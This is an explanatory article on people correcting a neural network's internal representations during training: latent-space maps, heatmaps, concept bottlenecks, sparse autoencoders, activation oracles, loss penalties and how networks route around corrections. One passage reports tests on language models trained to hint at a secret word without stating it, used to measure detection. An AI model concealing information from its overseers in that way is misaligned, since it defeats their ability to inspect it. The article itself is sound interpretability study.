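# Human correction of a neural network's internal representations during training, and whether it scales

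## What it means to correct a network's internals while it trains

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. People usually supervise it from the outside by supplying the right answers and measuring how often the network reproduces them. Some researchers also supervise its internals by showing a person what the network has learned to detect in its inputs so far, asking which parts of that are wrong, and using the reply to change the network as it trains. This work goes by several names, including explanatory interactive learning and human-in-the-loop training, and much of it concerns image classifiers with a handful of classes. It is far less clear whether the approach works for a large model with millions of internal concepts, or for a task where no expert knows which concepts are right.

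*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to tell five species of bird apart in photographs. The network learns two patterns for each species, called part-prototypes, and scores a photograph by how closely patches of it match them. After a first round of training, someone the paper calls only "the user" looked at each pattern next to the photographs that matched it best. Several patterns matched the background instead of the bird, with branches for two species and sky for another. The user rejected these patterns, and training resumed with a penalty on any pattern that resembled a rejected one. Most of the rejected patterns did not return, but for one species the network replaced the branches with a chain that also appeared in the pictures, and the user had to reject that too. After two rounds of correction,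 the user accepted all ten patterns.

The average F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that counts both false alarms and misses, rose from 0.56 to 0.62 on test photographs. Scores rose for four species and fell slightly for one. The gain is modest, and the setting was favourable because the researchers had picked the species on which the background did the most harm. The collection also has only about 20 test photographs per species. The patterns themselves changed more. One pattern's score for how precisely it responds to the relevant part of the picture rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

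### Training, and what there is to look at inside

A network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to its weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The weights are adjustable numbers that hold everything the network has learned. In an image classifier, the first list contains the pixel values and the last contains one score per class.

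Training sets the weights. The network computes answers for a batch of examples, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between those answers and the right ones into a single number, larger when the answers are worse. Calculus gives the slope of the loss for each weight, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The training program then moves every weight a small step the other way:

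new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it many thousands of times. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training, which people can use to inspect a partly trained network. Fine-tuning means running more gradient descent on an already trained network, usually with new examples or a changed loss. The bird network was fine-tuned after each round of objections. *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) instead let people step in at epochs 25, 30, 35 and 40 of a single run. The difference matters little here, because in both cases the person's judgement ends up in the weights.

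A network's internal representation of an input is the list of numbers that a layer computes for it. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis*, calls the space containing these lists the layer's "latent space". A layer with 500 outputs represents each photograph as a point in a 500-dimensional space. A concept, meaning a property with an everyday name such as "striped chest", may correspond to a direction or region in that space.

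Some concepts have a neuron (one entry in the list) to themselves, but a single neuron in a language model may respond to legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network overlays many concepts on the same neurons. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) see recent evidence for this idea. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must track three properties that seldom occur together. It can give each property its own direction in the plane of the two neurons' values, with 120 degrees between them. One of the neurons then reads 1 for one property and −0.5 for each of the other two, so it responds to all three. A later layer can still tell the properties apart by measuring along each direction and ignoring negative readings. The properties interfere only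 when two occur at once, and each then reads at half strength.

Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated things. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, gives three others. In the simplest, the concepts have perfectly separate directions that happen not to line up with the neurons. Whatever the cause, a person who removes a neuron because it responds to water may also remove part of the network's representation of a beak. Tools for human correction therefore tend to display something other than raw neurons. Some designers build the network around named concepts from the start, as in a concept bottleneck model, and others train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the overlapping features.

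### The loop

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of training as a cycle of selecting examples, explaining the network's predictions, obtaining feedback and revising the model. The same cycle applies to correcting internal representations.

1. Show the internal state. Training pauses, and a tool turns the numbers in some layer into a display, which may be a map, a heatmap, a list of concepts or a description in words. Nobody can look at everything, so someone or something has to choose. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) separates systems that pick the examples themselves, often ones on which the model is uncertain, from systems in which the person goes looking.

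2. Let a person judge it. In the bird study the judgement was a tick or a cross. In HILL the person sees each input as a dot on a flat map of the latent space and drags dots or whole clusters to where they ought to be. Friedrich and colleagues point out that people find it easier to say what is wrong than what is right, partly because the irrelevant area of an image is usually much larger than the relevant one.

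3. Turn the judgement into a training signal. The most common way is an extra term in the loss, so that gradient descent reduces the person's objection along with the ordinary errors. Some methods add new training examples instead.

4. Train on and look again. The chain in the bird pictures is the reason for this step, and it is not a freak. When Friedrich and colleagues discouraged a network from using coloured patches in skin images, their heatmaps brought out another cue that they had not known about, the dark corners of the pictures.

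Many experiments run this loop without a person. In one experiment, Friedrich and colleagues trained a network for 50 epochs on images with a misleading coloured square, then began applying corrections from stored masks that marked where the square was. Simulated corrections like these test whether the training signal works, but not whether a person would have noticed the square or marked it properly.

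### Right answers for the wrong reason

People go to the trouble of correcting the internals of a network that may already score well because the loss depends only on the network's answers. Any internal method that produces the right answers on the training examples gives a low loss, and a test set collected in the same way will not expose a bad method.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious if it links the right answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The correlation may exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend their time near water, or it may come from how someone gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures. The survey's real examples include models for diagnosing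 pneumonia or dementia that depended on hospital identifiers or image quality.

Researchers often study the problem on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a version in which 95% of the training images of each kind of bird have the matching background. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (2021) reports a harsher version, with 90% matching in training and the proportions reversed at test. Ordinary training reached 66% accuracy on the reversed test, against 90% for a model trained on images with balanced backgrounds. A classifier that used only the background would have scored about 10% on that test and 90% on an unreversed one. So the network had learned something about the birds, but it also relied on the background, which would have helped it on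 an unreversed test.

The survey gives reasons why training tends towards shortcuts. A shortcut may be easier to learn than the real cue, or less noisy. Models with far more weights than they need are more prone to shortcuts, since they can learn the shortcut and memorise the few training examples that contradict it. This is a reason to doubt that the problem will go away as models grow.

Fixing a network's reliance on a misleading cue doesn't always require inspecting its internals. If someone already knows that backgrounds mislead and can collect balanced pictures, doing so is simpler. The case for inspection is strongest when nobody suspected the cue beforehand, or when no data exist without it. Either way, a person has to be involved, because the data alone cannot show which correlations are spurious. If the task were to name the habitat instead of the bird, the network should rely on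 the water, and the bird would be the shortcut.

### Other ways for people to intervene

Labelling is the most common human contribution to machine learning. *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) separates work on the data, such as annotation, from work that intervenes in the training of the model. Friedrich and colleagues explain that labels fall short for correcting a network's internals because a corrected label can help only when the network's answer was wrong. If the network calls a duck on a pond a waterbird because of the pond, the labeller agrees with the answer, and the network keeps relying on the pond.

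A person can also change an internal value in the network for one input, after which the network recomputes its answer but its weights stay the same. This is prediction-time correction. *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information* (2017) combines it with training-time correction in a system that captions videos. A person who sees a poor caption supplies the topic it missed. The software finds the neurons associated with that topic and raises their values by the average they reach in training videos that contain it. This repair applies to only one video, so the software then fine-tunes the part of the network that encodes videos until it produces values close to the raised ones on its own, while a penalty keeps the weights near their old settings. The researchers hope the network will then caption similar videos correctly without human help, and they illustrate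 this with captions for unseen halves of four videos.

Finally, a person can edit a finished model directly, for instance by deleting a bad pattern, without training it further. Bontempelli and colleagues object that the pattern may return if nothing in the model's loss discourages it. But a penalty in the loss only discourages a bad pattern and doesn't rule it out. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents an editing tool that is guaranteed to follow the user's verdicts whenever possible, and compares it with the method from the bird study. Given the same feedback, the older method still produced a model in which 6.3% of the patterns focused on the misleading cue. The comparison rests on one user and comes from the makers of the rival tool. Further training does allow the model to learn a new pattern in place of the bad one, though the replacement may be either a relevant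 feature, such as a bird's head, or another misleading one, such as a chain.

### What "beyond simple tasks" could mean

People who ask whether human correction scales may mean any of five things, and success on one is weak evidence about the others.

The amount of human work depends most obviously on the number of classes or concepts. HILL's participants worked with 10 classes in one task and 13 in the other. The bird study showed ten patterns, each with the five photographs that matched it best, so each round had 50 pictures to judge. The full collection has 200 species, and with the same settings a round would have 2,000 pictures.

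HILL's image classifier has nine layers with weights, and Friedrich and colleagues left large pre-trained models to future work. A larger network doesn't necessarily give the person more to look at, since ten classes still make ten clusters on a map. But it takes more computation to train, and it can probably work around a correction more easily by learning the forbidden thing through another internal route.

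Longer outputs also give a person more internal representations to search for a fault. A bird classifier outputs one label and the captioning system outputs one sentence, but a language model that writes several pages computes a new representation at every layer for every word or word fragment.

It also matters whether experts can name the features that should count. Anyone can see that a branch is not part of a bird. But HILL's other task was to recognise activities such as walking from wearable sensors, and few people could say what a correct internal representation of an accelerometer signal would look like, even with only a few classes.

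The last measure is expert time. *SpaceEditing* (2022), another system in which users move points on a map, gave users 20, 25 or 45 minutes per dataset, depending on its difficulty. The researchers fixed these limits in advance, so the times are weak evidence of how long users would need to reach a result that satisfied them. Preparing the material can also take manual work. The method in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) starts from 287 masks that someone marked by hand.

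An experiment can be large on one of these measures and tiny on the rest. Fine-tuning a model of several billion weights with six named concepts would show how correction works in a large model, but not how it works with many concepts. A program that issued a million simulated corrections would test a large number of corrections, but it wouldn't show how much expert time they require because no expert would be making them.

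## How internal states are shown to people who are not specialists

People cannot judge a network's internal state by reading a list of 500 numbers, so every method of human correction depends on a display. These displays range from scatter plots to plain English sentences, and each omits much of what the numbers contain. The omissions matter more here than in a teaching tool because the person's judgment of the display is used to change the network.

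### Maps of the latent space

A map shows each input as a dot. The software passes, say, a thousand photographs through the network, takes the 500 numbers that one layer computes for each photograph, and boils them down to two, which become the dot's coordinates. The simplest way to do this is a linear projection:

position on the map = P × internal representation

Here P is a table with 2 rows and 500 columns. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of choosing P, finds the two perpendicular directions along which the photographs differ most. Two popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, move the dots until photographs close together in the latent space are also close together on the page. They tend to produce tidier clusters than PCA, but the distance between two clusters means little.

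A two-dimensional map shows a person which inputs the network treats as similar, and tools like HILL let them drag a misplaced dot to the cluster where it belongs. Two photographs that the network separates easily may land on the same spot because they differ only in directions that the projection onto the map ignores. In a 500-dimensional representation, dragging a dot fixes two numbers and leaves 498 dimensions free, so infinitely many internal representations would put the dot where the person wants it, and the training method must select one.

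People who use a map during training also need to compare it between epochs. If the software chooses a new projection each time, a dot may move because the network changed or because the projection did. PCA can produce mirror images, since an axis and its reverse fit the data equally well, so a cluster of sparrows may jump from the left edge to the right without any weight having changed. t-SNE can produce different maps from identical numbers if the runs start from different random arrangements. Keeping one projection throughout avoids this problem, because a dot then moves only when the network's numbers for that photograph change. However, the projection is suited to the epoch at which someone chose it. If the network later learns to separate two species along a direction that the projection ignores, the map will still show them mixed together, and the person may waste time trying to separate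 them.

### Heatmaps over the input

A heatmap colours the parts of an input that mattered most to the network's answer. Some methods cover parts of an image one at a time and record how far the score for the predicted class falls. Others calculate how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly, using the same calculus that training uses to calculate how the loss changes with each weight. A person can respond to either kind of heatmap by painting over a region that should not count.

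A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a network's answer, but not what the network detected there. Suppose a network mistakes a photograph of a Savannah sparrow, a small brown bird with a striped chest, for a Le Conte's sparrow. If the heatmap highlights the branch the bird is perched on, the person knows what to object to. If it highlights the chest, the person learns little about the error, because the heatmap could look the same whether the chest mattered for its colour or its outline, and the network may not have detected the stripes at all. Schwalbe makes the general point that heatmaps are a simple approximation of the network's behaviour on one input and give no insight into its internal encodings.

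These heatmaps can also mislead people about which regions influence the network. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier evidence that such heatmaps often look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. It also cites findings that users credit highlighted regions with influence they do not have.

### Named concepts

A concept bottleneck model does put names to what the network has detected. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, describe it as two functions, one after the other:

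concepts = g(input)

answer = f(concepts)

The concept encoder g takes the photograph and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each concept on a fixed list. The task predictor f uses only those numbers, and is usually a simple function such as a weighted sum. The bird model distinguishes Savannah from Le Conte's sparrows with six concepts: warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest. Users see six boxes, blue for a concept the encoder has detected and grey for one it has not.

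The grey "striped chest" box now shows why the model misidentified the sparrow. Suppose, using invented weights, that f adds 2 to the Savannah score for a striped chest and 1 for a white throat, subtracts 1.5 for a warm-coloured eyebrow, and outputs "Savannah" when the total is above zero. The encoder detected the throat and the eyebrow but missed the stripes, so the total is −0.5 and the output is "Le Conte's". When the person turns the grey box blue, the total rises to 1.5 and the output changes to "Savannah". This prediction-time correction does not change the encoder, so the encoder will probably miss the stripes again in a similar photograph.

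Designers can train g and f separately on the correct concepts and answers, train g first and then train f on its outputs, or train both together. A known problem with joint training is that g can pass extra information to f through the concept values, because these are fractions rather than yes or no. A value of 0.62 for "striped chest" may then encode something besides stripes. Bogani and colleagues trained the two functions separately, so g was not rewarded for passing extra information.

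The concept names usually come from labelled data. The bird encoder needed 28,470 concept labels, while 51 photographs were enough to train the predictor. The display leaves out anything that nobody named. A bottleneck model with these six concepts has no box for "branch", so if the encoder turns "white throat" on partly because of the branch, the person sees only a blue box.

### Features with machine-written labels

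A sparse autoencoder works the other way round, and builds its list from what an already trained network represents. It reads the internal representation h of one layer and computes

features = max(0, A × h + a)

reconstruction = B × features + b

where A and B are tables of weights, a and b are lists of numbers, and there are typically many more features than numbers in h. Training pushes the reconstruction towards h while charging for every active feature:

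loss = (distance between h and its reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The setting λ controls the weight of the second term. A larger λ leaves fewer features active for any one input and makes the reconstruction worse.

The earlier example of superposition, in which two neurons carry three properties at angles of 120 degrees, shows how this method separates properties that a single neuron mixes. If only the second property is present, the two neurons read −0.5 and 0.87. Measuring this pair along the three directions gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero leaves 0, 1 and 0, so only the second feature is active. Multiplying its value by its direction recovers the original pair.

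The features have no names at this stage, so software collects the inputs on which each one is strongest and gives them to a language model, which writes a short label. People could do this for a few dozen features but hardly for millions. The person then sees the label, some example inputs and the feature's strength on each. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025), which builds its dictionary by a related method, gives an example from a 70-billion-weight language model. One entry responds to the word "How". Its strength is 4.3 when the word opens a question, and about 2 when "How make autoscroll in Scintilla?" appears in the middle of a line. Even for this entry, which the researchers picked by hand, a one-word label would hide that difference.

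For the sparrow, an autoencoder trained on the classifier's internal representations might list "thin twigs" at 2.1, "blurred green background" at 1.4 and "streaked brown feathers" at 0.3 (these entries are also invented). The person learns that the classifier barely responds to the streaks but responds strongly to the twigs, which would never have been on a list of bird concepts. They can switch a feature off for this photograph, or mark it as one that training should discourage. The list does not show whether the twigs influenced the answer, since later layers may not use a strong feature.

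*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, applies the same display to training. Its example is a text in which a language model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. For each feature, the software measures how far the gradient points along the feature's direction, weights this by the feature's strength and averages over the text. The result is a labelled list of what a training step on that text would strengthen or weaken. The list included arithmetic, pirate talk, an encouraging tone and transitional phrases beginning with "So". A person who wants only the arithmetic can say so before the weights are updated. Goodfire calls this a toy example, and the essay does not test whether people choose well from such lists.

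The autoencoder's reconstruction of h is never exact, so part of h is always lost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, also lists features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that fail to reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. The last problem complicates human correction, because if a person objects to feature 4,071 and the retrained autoencoder has no such feature, it is unclear what the objection was about.

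### Descriptions in ordinary language

A language model's last step turns numbers into words by multiplying the final layer's output by a table of weights, which gives a score for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary. A technique called the logit lens applies that step to an earlier layer to list the tokens that would score highest if the model stopped there. But earlier layers may encode information differently from the last one, in which case the list is garbled.

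Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with what they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer they measured how a small change in the internal representation alters the final layer's numbers, at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. This gives one table J per layer, and the display is

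token scores = softmax(W × norm(J × internal representation))

where W is the model's usual table for turning numbers into words, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. A person reads the top few words for each token and layer. When the researchers asked the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, "halfway" and "done" ranked near the top at intermediate layers, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the reply.

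The listed words can be hard to interpret. Those from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and the basic method covers only concepts that fit in a single token. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism", which a model may split into several pieces, so a person who sees "photo" on the list cannot tell which word it belongs to.

Other researchers train a second model to write whole answers to English questions about the first model's internal representations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced one such method, LatentQA, in 2024. Barez and colleagues describe how the training examples are made. In their example, a prompt instructs the first model to reply with a touch of triumphant hubris. The software saves the model's internal representation at the last token and pairs it with a question about how the assistant responds and an answer that mentions self-assured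 victory. A third language model writes the prompts, questions and answers. The second model trains on many examples until it can answer new questions about representations that were not in its training data.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train this kind of model on a wider mixture of about a million examples. (Activations are the values in an internal representation.) The typed question contains a placeholder for each borrowed representation v. After an early layer of the oracle, the software adds v to the oracle's own representation h at the placeholder:

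new h = h + (length of h) × v ÷ (length of v)

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so that representations from different layers are comparable in size. Training an oracle for a 70-billion-weight model took the equivalent of 90 hours on one advanced chip, so model size is not a major obstacle to building this display.

In one test, the researchers tried the oracle on 20 language models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best rival method that looks inside the model. This is a real improvement, but the oracle was still wrong in most cases, and people are probably more likely to believe a wrong answer when it is a full sentence than when it is a garbled list.

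*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a less visible failure: an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the internal representation and then answer from that text alone. Its answers may be correct, but anyone could get them by reading the prompt. Barez and colleagues cite studies that found such failures severe and widespread in existing systems. The secret-word test partly guards against this failure, because the word does not occur in the prompts.

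The person cannot edit these descriptions directly, the way they can click a box or drag a dot. In principle, they could type the answer the oracle should have given. Gradient descent could then update the first model by backpropagating the difference between the two answers through the oracle, but the correction would be only as good as the oracle.

### Whether people can read the displays

Barez and colleagues suggest four kinds of test for these displays. People can try to predict, with and without the display, what a network will do on new inputs. They can also try to identify the cause of an error or propose an intervention that fixes it, and researchers can count how often they succeed. Several people can interpret the same display, and a statistic such as Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond chance. If two people agree on 80% of labels and would have agreed on 50% by chance,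 kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

The best-known figure for how many concepts people can handle comes from a prediction test by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They showed photographs to 125 online workers, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Three groups marked which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in each photograph, then guessed which of four scene types the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images of each scene type instead of concepts.

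| Display | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people spotted | Correct predictions of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | n/a | 60.0% |

For the concept displays, the last column is based on the answer that followed from the concepts people had marked. When shown more concepts, people took longer and missed more of them, but their predictions hardly changed. Concepts did not do much better than example images, and individual scores varied so widely that gaps of 3.2 to 4.8 points are weak evidence of any benefit. The researchers also used only photographs on which the full set of concepts gave the same answer as the network, which favoured the concept displays.

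The limit of 32 comes from a separate question about preference. Participants chose between displays with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after being told that more concepts explained more of the network's predictions. Of these participants, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. So 32 is roughly where people stop wanting more concepts, and the study did not find a number at which their understanding breaks down. Some methods display far more than 32. The bottleneck model that Ramaswamy and colleagues examined uses 112 bird concepts, and two other methods draw on 1,197. Bogani and colleagues cite this work as their reason for stopping at six.

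The limit applies to what is on the screen, so it doesn't rule out using a dictionary of a million features. Only a small share of them are active for any one photograph, and software can show the strongest twenty. But the person would then judge only the features the software selected, and would miss a shortcut that ranked twenty-first.

Showing people only six concepts alongside a network's answer may help them when the network is wrong. In Bogani and colleagues' experiment on fraudulent emails, people who saw the network's answer and its concepts classified 83% of emails correctly, against 81% for people who saw only the answer, which is no clear difference. On emails the network got wrong, the figures were 68% and 55%. Each person saw only two such emails, and the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. A benefit of this kind would matter for correction, because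 people can correct a network only if they notice that it has gone wrong.

The internals of a language model are harder to make readable. In PatchLens, a browser tool, a person types a prompt and sees a grid with a row for each token, a column for each layer and the logit lens's top word in each cell. Dragging a cell from the grid for "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" onto the grid for a sentence about the Colosseum copies the internal representation across, and can change the model's answer from Rome to Paris. The change happens at prediction time, as with the clicked box.

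In a study of 61 people without a background in AI, Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an established teaching tool that shows a language model's components. On 13 questions about how language models produce text, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study did not establish which tool teaches more, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely. Transformer Explainer users were also more interested in AI from the start.

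PatchLens led more people to write their own prompts, with 21 of its 32 users writing at least one from scratch, compared with 1 of the 29 others. Its users also reported somewhat lower mental demand. They rated their own understanding slightly higher than the others did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), despite answering fewer questions correctly. Neither difference is statistically conclusive, but the mismatch is a reason not to treat users' confidence as evidence of comprehension. None of the 13 questions required finding a fault in an internal representation, so the study provides little evidence about whether non-specialists could correct one.

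### Popular displays and faithful ones

A display is faithful if it matches how the network works. Barez and colleagues warn that research tends to reward explanations that persuade people, because studies often check whether an output is understandable and less often whether it is true of the network. Even a good score on a prediction test doesn't prove that a display is faithful. Suppose a feature is labeled "striped chest" but responds to grass stems, and striped sparrows usually stand in grass. People will agree about the label and usually predict well from it, but their predictions will fail for a striped sparrow on a fence.

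The way to find out is to change something and see whether the effect matches the display. One can paint out the stripes and check whether the feature weakens, or set the feature to zero and check whether the answer changes. For a sparse autoencoder there is also an overall check on how much it leaves out. Researchers replace the internal representation with its reconstruction and measure how much of the network's performance survives:

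share recovered = (loss with nothing − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with nothing − original loss)

"With nothing" means with the layer blanked out. If the loss is 2 normally, 10 with the layer blanked out and 2.8 with the reconstruction, the share is 7.2 ÷ 8, or 90%. The missing 10% might still contain what a person would have objected to.

Concept bottleneck models have an advantage here because their answer depends only on the displayed values, although what those values respond to in the photograph still needs checking. Concept displays that researchers add to a finished network have no such guarantee. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using two different collections of annotated photographs, and 60 of the neurons got very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second, and a user who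 saw only one of these labels would have had no reason to doubt it.

They also compared how easily a model can learn bird species and the concepts that are supposed to explain them. On a score with a maximum of 100%, the model being explained reached a median of 66% for species. To test concepts like those in the bottleneck models, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of a network that had learned from general photographs. These classifiers reached a median of 2%. It would be odd for a model to recognise species using concepts that are so much harder to learn than the species themselves. The two scores are not fully comparable, though, because a network trained on birds might represent the concepts better.

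Goodfire points out that the meaning of a network's components drifts during training, so tools for reading them can become outdated. A label checked at epoch 25 may be wrong by epoch 40. There is some evidence that a display can still work after a round of training, because Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an original model and then applied it, without further training, to fine-tuned versions, including the ones with the secret words. The oracles worked better there than the alternatives, but at 21% they would need a lot of checking before anyone changed a network's weights based on their output.

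## How a correction changes the weights, and what theory says it costs

Gradient descent updates the weights using a loss and its gradients, so a person's objection to a branch has no effect until software turns it into numbers. Researchers have several ways to do this, which differ in what the person must do and in how they constrain the network.

### Penalising marked regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed a penalty for relying on parts of an input that should not count. The person paints over those parts in some of the training examples, and training then minimises

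loss = sum of −log(probability of the right class) + λ₁ × sum of (A × slope)² + λ₂ × sum of (weight)²

The first sum is the ordinary loss over all the training examples. The second runs over every pixel of every example. A is 1 if the person marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 otherwise. The slope is the rate at which the sum of the log class probabilities changes as the pixel changes. The last sum is a standard penalty on large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties. With λ₁ at 1,000, the value in most of the experiments, a marked pixel with a slope of 0.02 adds 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 to the loss. Giving the right class a probability of only 67% adds about the same amount, so the penalty is large enough to push gradient descent toward making the pixel matter less.

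The method pushes irrelevant slopes down instead of pushing relevant ones up because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant slope should be. People usually choose λ₁, the penalty's weight, by trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out examples. If those examples contain the same misleading cue, this approach will favour a penalty that is too weak. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about the same size.

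In one toy problem, a network could sort images of 5 by 5 pixels by whether the four corners matched or by whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. Without masks, it always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners made it switch to the top row, but this took about 1,000 masks, or 5% of the images. When every training batch included masked images, 50 masks were enough. Like a heatmap, a mask can only mark regions, so it can exclude a branch but not the colour of a bird's chest.

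### Concept labels and internal targets

A person can also say what the network should have detected. The training program then adds a term for each concept:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of (predicted concept − labelled concept)²

The labelled concept is 1 if the person says it is present and 0 if not, and λ again sets the strength. If the bird encoder misses a striped chest, the person marks it as present and the photograph goes back into training with that label. *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information* used this kind of loss to train a captioning system on 100 topics that software had extracted from about 40 human descriptions of each video. The captions' score for overlap with human captions rose from 0.416 to 0.446, so the extra term did not make the system worse at its task.

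These labels require a yes or no for every concept in every labelled example. In a concept bottleneck model the answer depends only on the concepts, but in other networks the extra term only makes "striped chest" readable from the internal representation, and the network may still base its answer on the branch.

The captioning system's repair for a single bad caption sets a target for the internal representation itself:

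loss = ‖v′ − v*‖² + μ × ‖θ′ − θ‖²

Here v′ is the internal representation that the encoder produces after the correction, and v* is the target. θ and θ′ are the encoder's weights before and after, and the double bars stand for the length of the difference between two lists of numbers. The setting μ controls how heavily the loss penalizes changes to the weights. Suppose an encoder has a single weight of 0.1 and outputs that weight, and the target is 0.8. With μ at 1, the loss is lowest when the new weight is 0.45, halfway to the target. Lowering μ to 0.1 moves the best weight to about 0.74, which fits this example better but risks making the encoder worse on others.

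The person supplies only the missing topic, such as "polar bear", and the software computes v*. The researchers took 20 test videos with inaccurate captions and corrected the system using the first half of each. Captions for the second half became more accurate in 17 of the 20, while scores on the whole test set hardly changed. The second half of a video is usually very like the first, so the 17 improvements are better evidence that the correction worked for that video than that it would help with other videos on the same topic. Dragging a dot in HILL also sets an internal target, though the person specifies only the dot's position on a map.

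### Removing a direction or filtering the gradient

If a concept corresponds to a direction in the latent space, the software can delete that direction whenever the network computes an internal representation h during training:

new h = h − (h · u) × u

The direction u is a vector of length 1, and h · u, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how much of h lies along it. If h is (3, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then h · u is 2.6, and subtracting 2.6u from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has nothing along u. Later layers never receive the part that was removed, so they can't learn to use it during training. Concept ablation fine-tuning applies this idea to language models.

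This takes the person little effort. They may only have to tick "thin twigs" on a list of features, and one tick applies to every input. But the correction depends heavily on the feature's label being right. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes an alternative, adversarial training, which doesn't require choosing a direction in advance. A second classifier learns to predict the shortcut from the internal representation, while the main network learns to make that prediction fail. This method requires someone to label the shortcut in the training examples.

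Filtering the gradient leaves h as it is and changes what the network learns from it. If g is the list of slopes of the loss for the entries of h, the software passes back

new g = g − (g · u) × u

so the layers before h get no instruction from this example to change h along u. The person again picks the directions, or describes them in words and lets software find them. The filter has an obvious gap, which is that later layers can still learn to make more use of whatever h already contains along u. Goodfire says that filtering out the pirate directions in its arithmetic example fails because the model finds another route. The company also claims to have methods that training has not yet got round, but those claims belong with the evidence from language models.

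### How a network gets round a correction

Suppose a classifier must separate two equally common species of sparrow and can use only one cue. A striped chest indicates the right species in 85% of the training photographs, and a branch does so in 95%, so training settles on the branch. A person then blocks the branch by one of the methods above. However, the photographs also have blurred green backgrounds, which indicate the same species as the branch 98% of the time, whether or not the branch is right. The background is therefore right with probability

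0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932

or about 93%, which still beats the stripes. The best loss that a classifier can reach is 0.20 with the branch, 0.25 with the background and 0.42 with the stripes. Gradient descent has no information about why the person objected to the branch, and moving to the background costs much less than moving to the stripes.

The copy doesn't have to be this close, because any cue that agrees with the branch more than about 89% of the time is a better cue than the stripes. Suppose the background has a copy that agrees with it 98% of the time, that copy has its own copy that agrees with it 98% of the time, and so on. The person must then block the branch and six successive copies before the stripes become the best cue available. A large network can represent more cues, so it probably has more such copies available.

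Real networks combine cues, but this may not help. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a linear classifier whose cues err independently of one another. Each cue gets a strength equal to its log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right, and the classifier adds up the strengths on each side. The stripes have a strength of 1.73 and the green background 2.62. So after the person has blocked the branch, a classifier that uses both remaining cues still follows the background whenever they disagree. The genuine cue wins every disagreement only if

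strength of the genuine cue > sum of the strengths of all unblocked shortcuts

Under this rule, a person doesn't always have to find every shortcut. Two shortcuts that are each right 75% of the time have strengths of 1.10 each, so together they outweigh the stripes, but if either one is blocked, the stripes outweigh the other.

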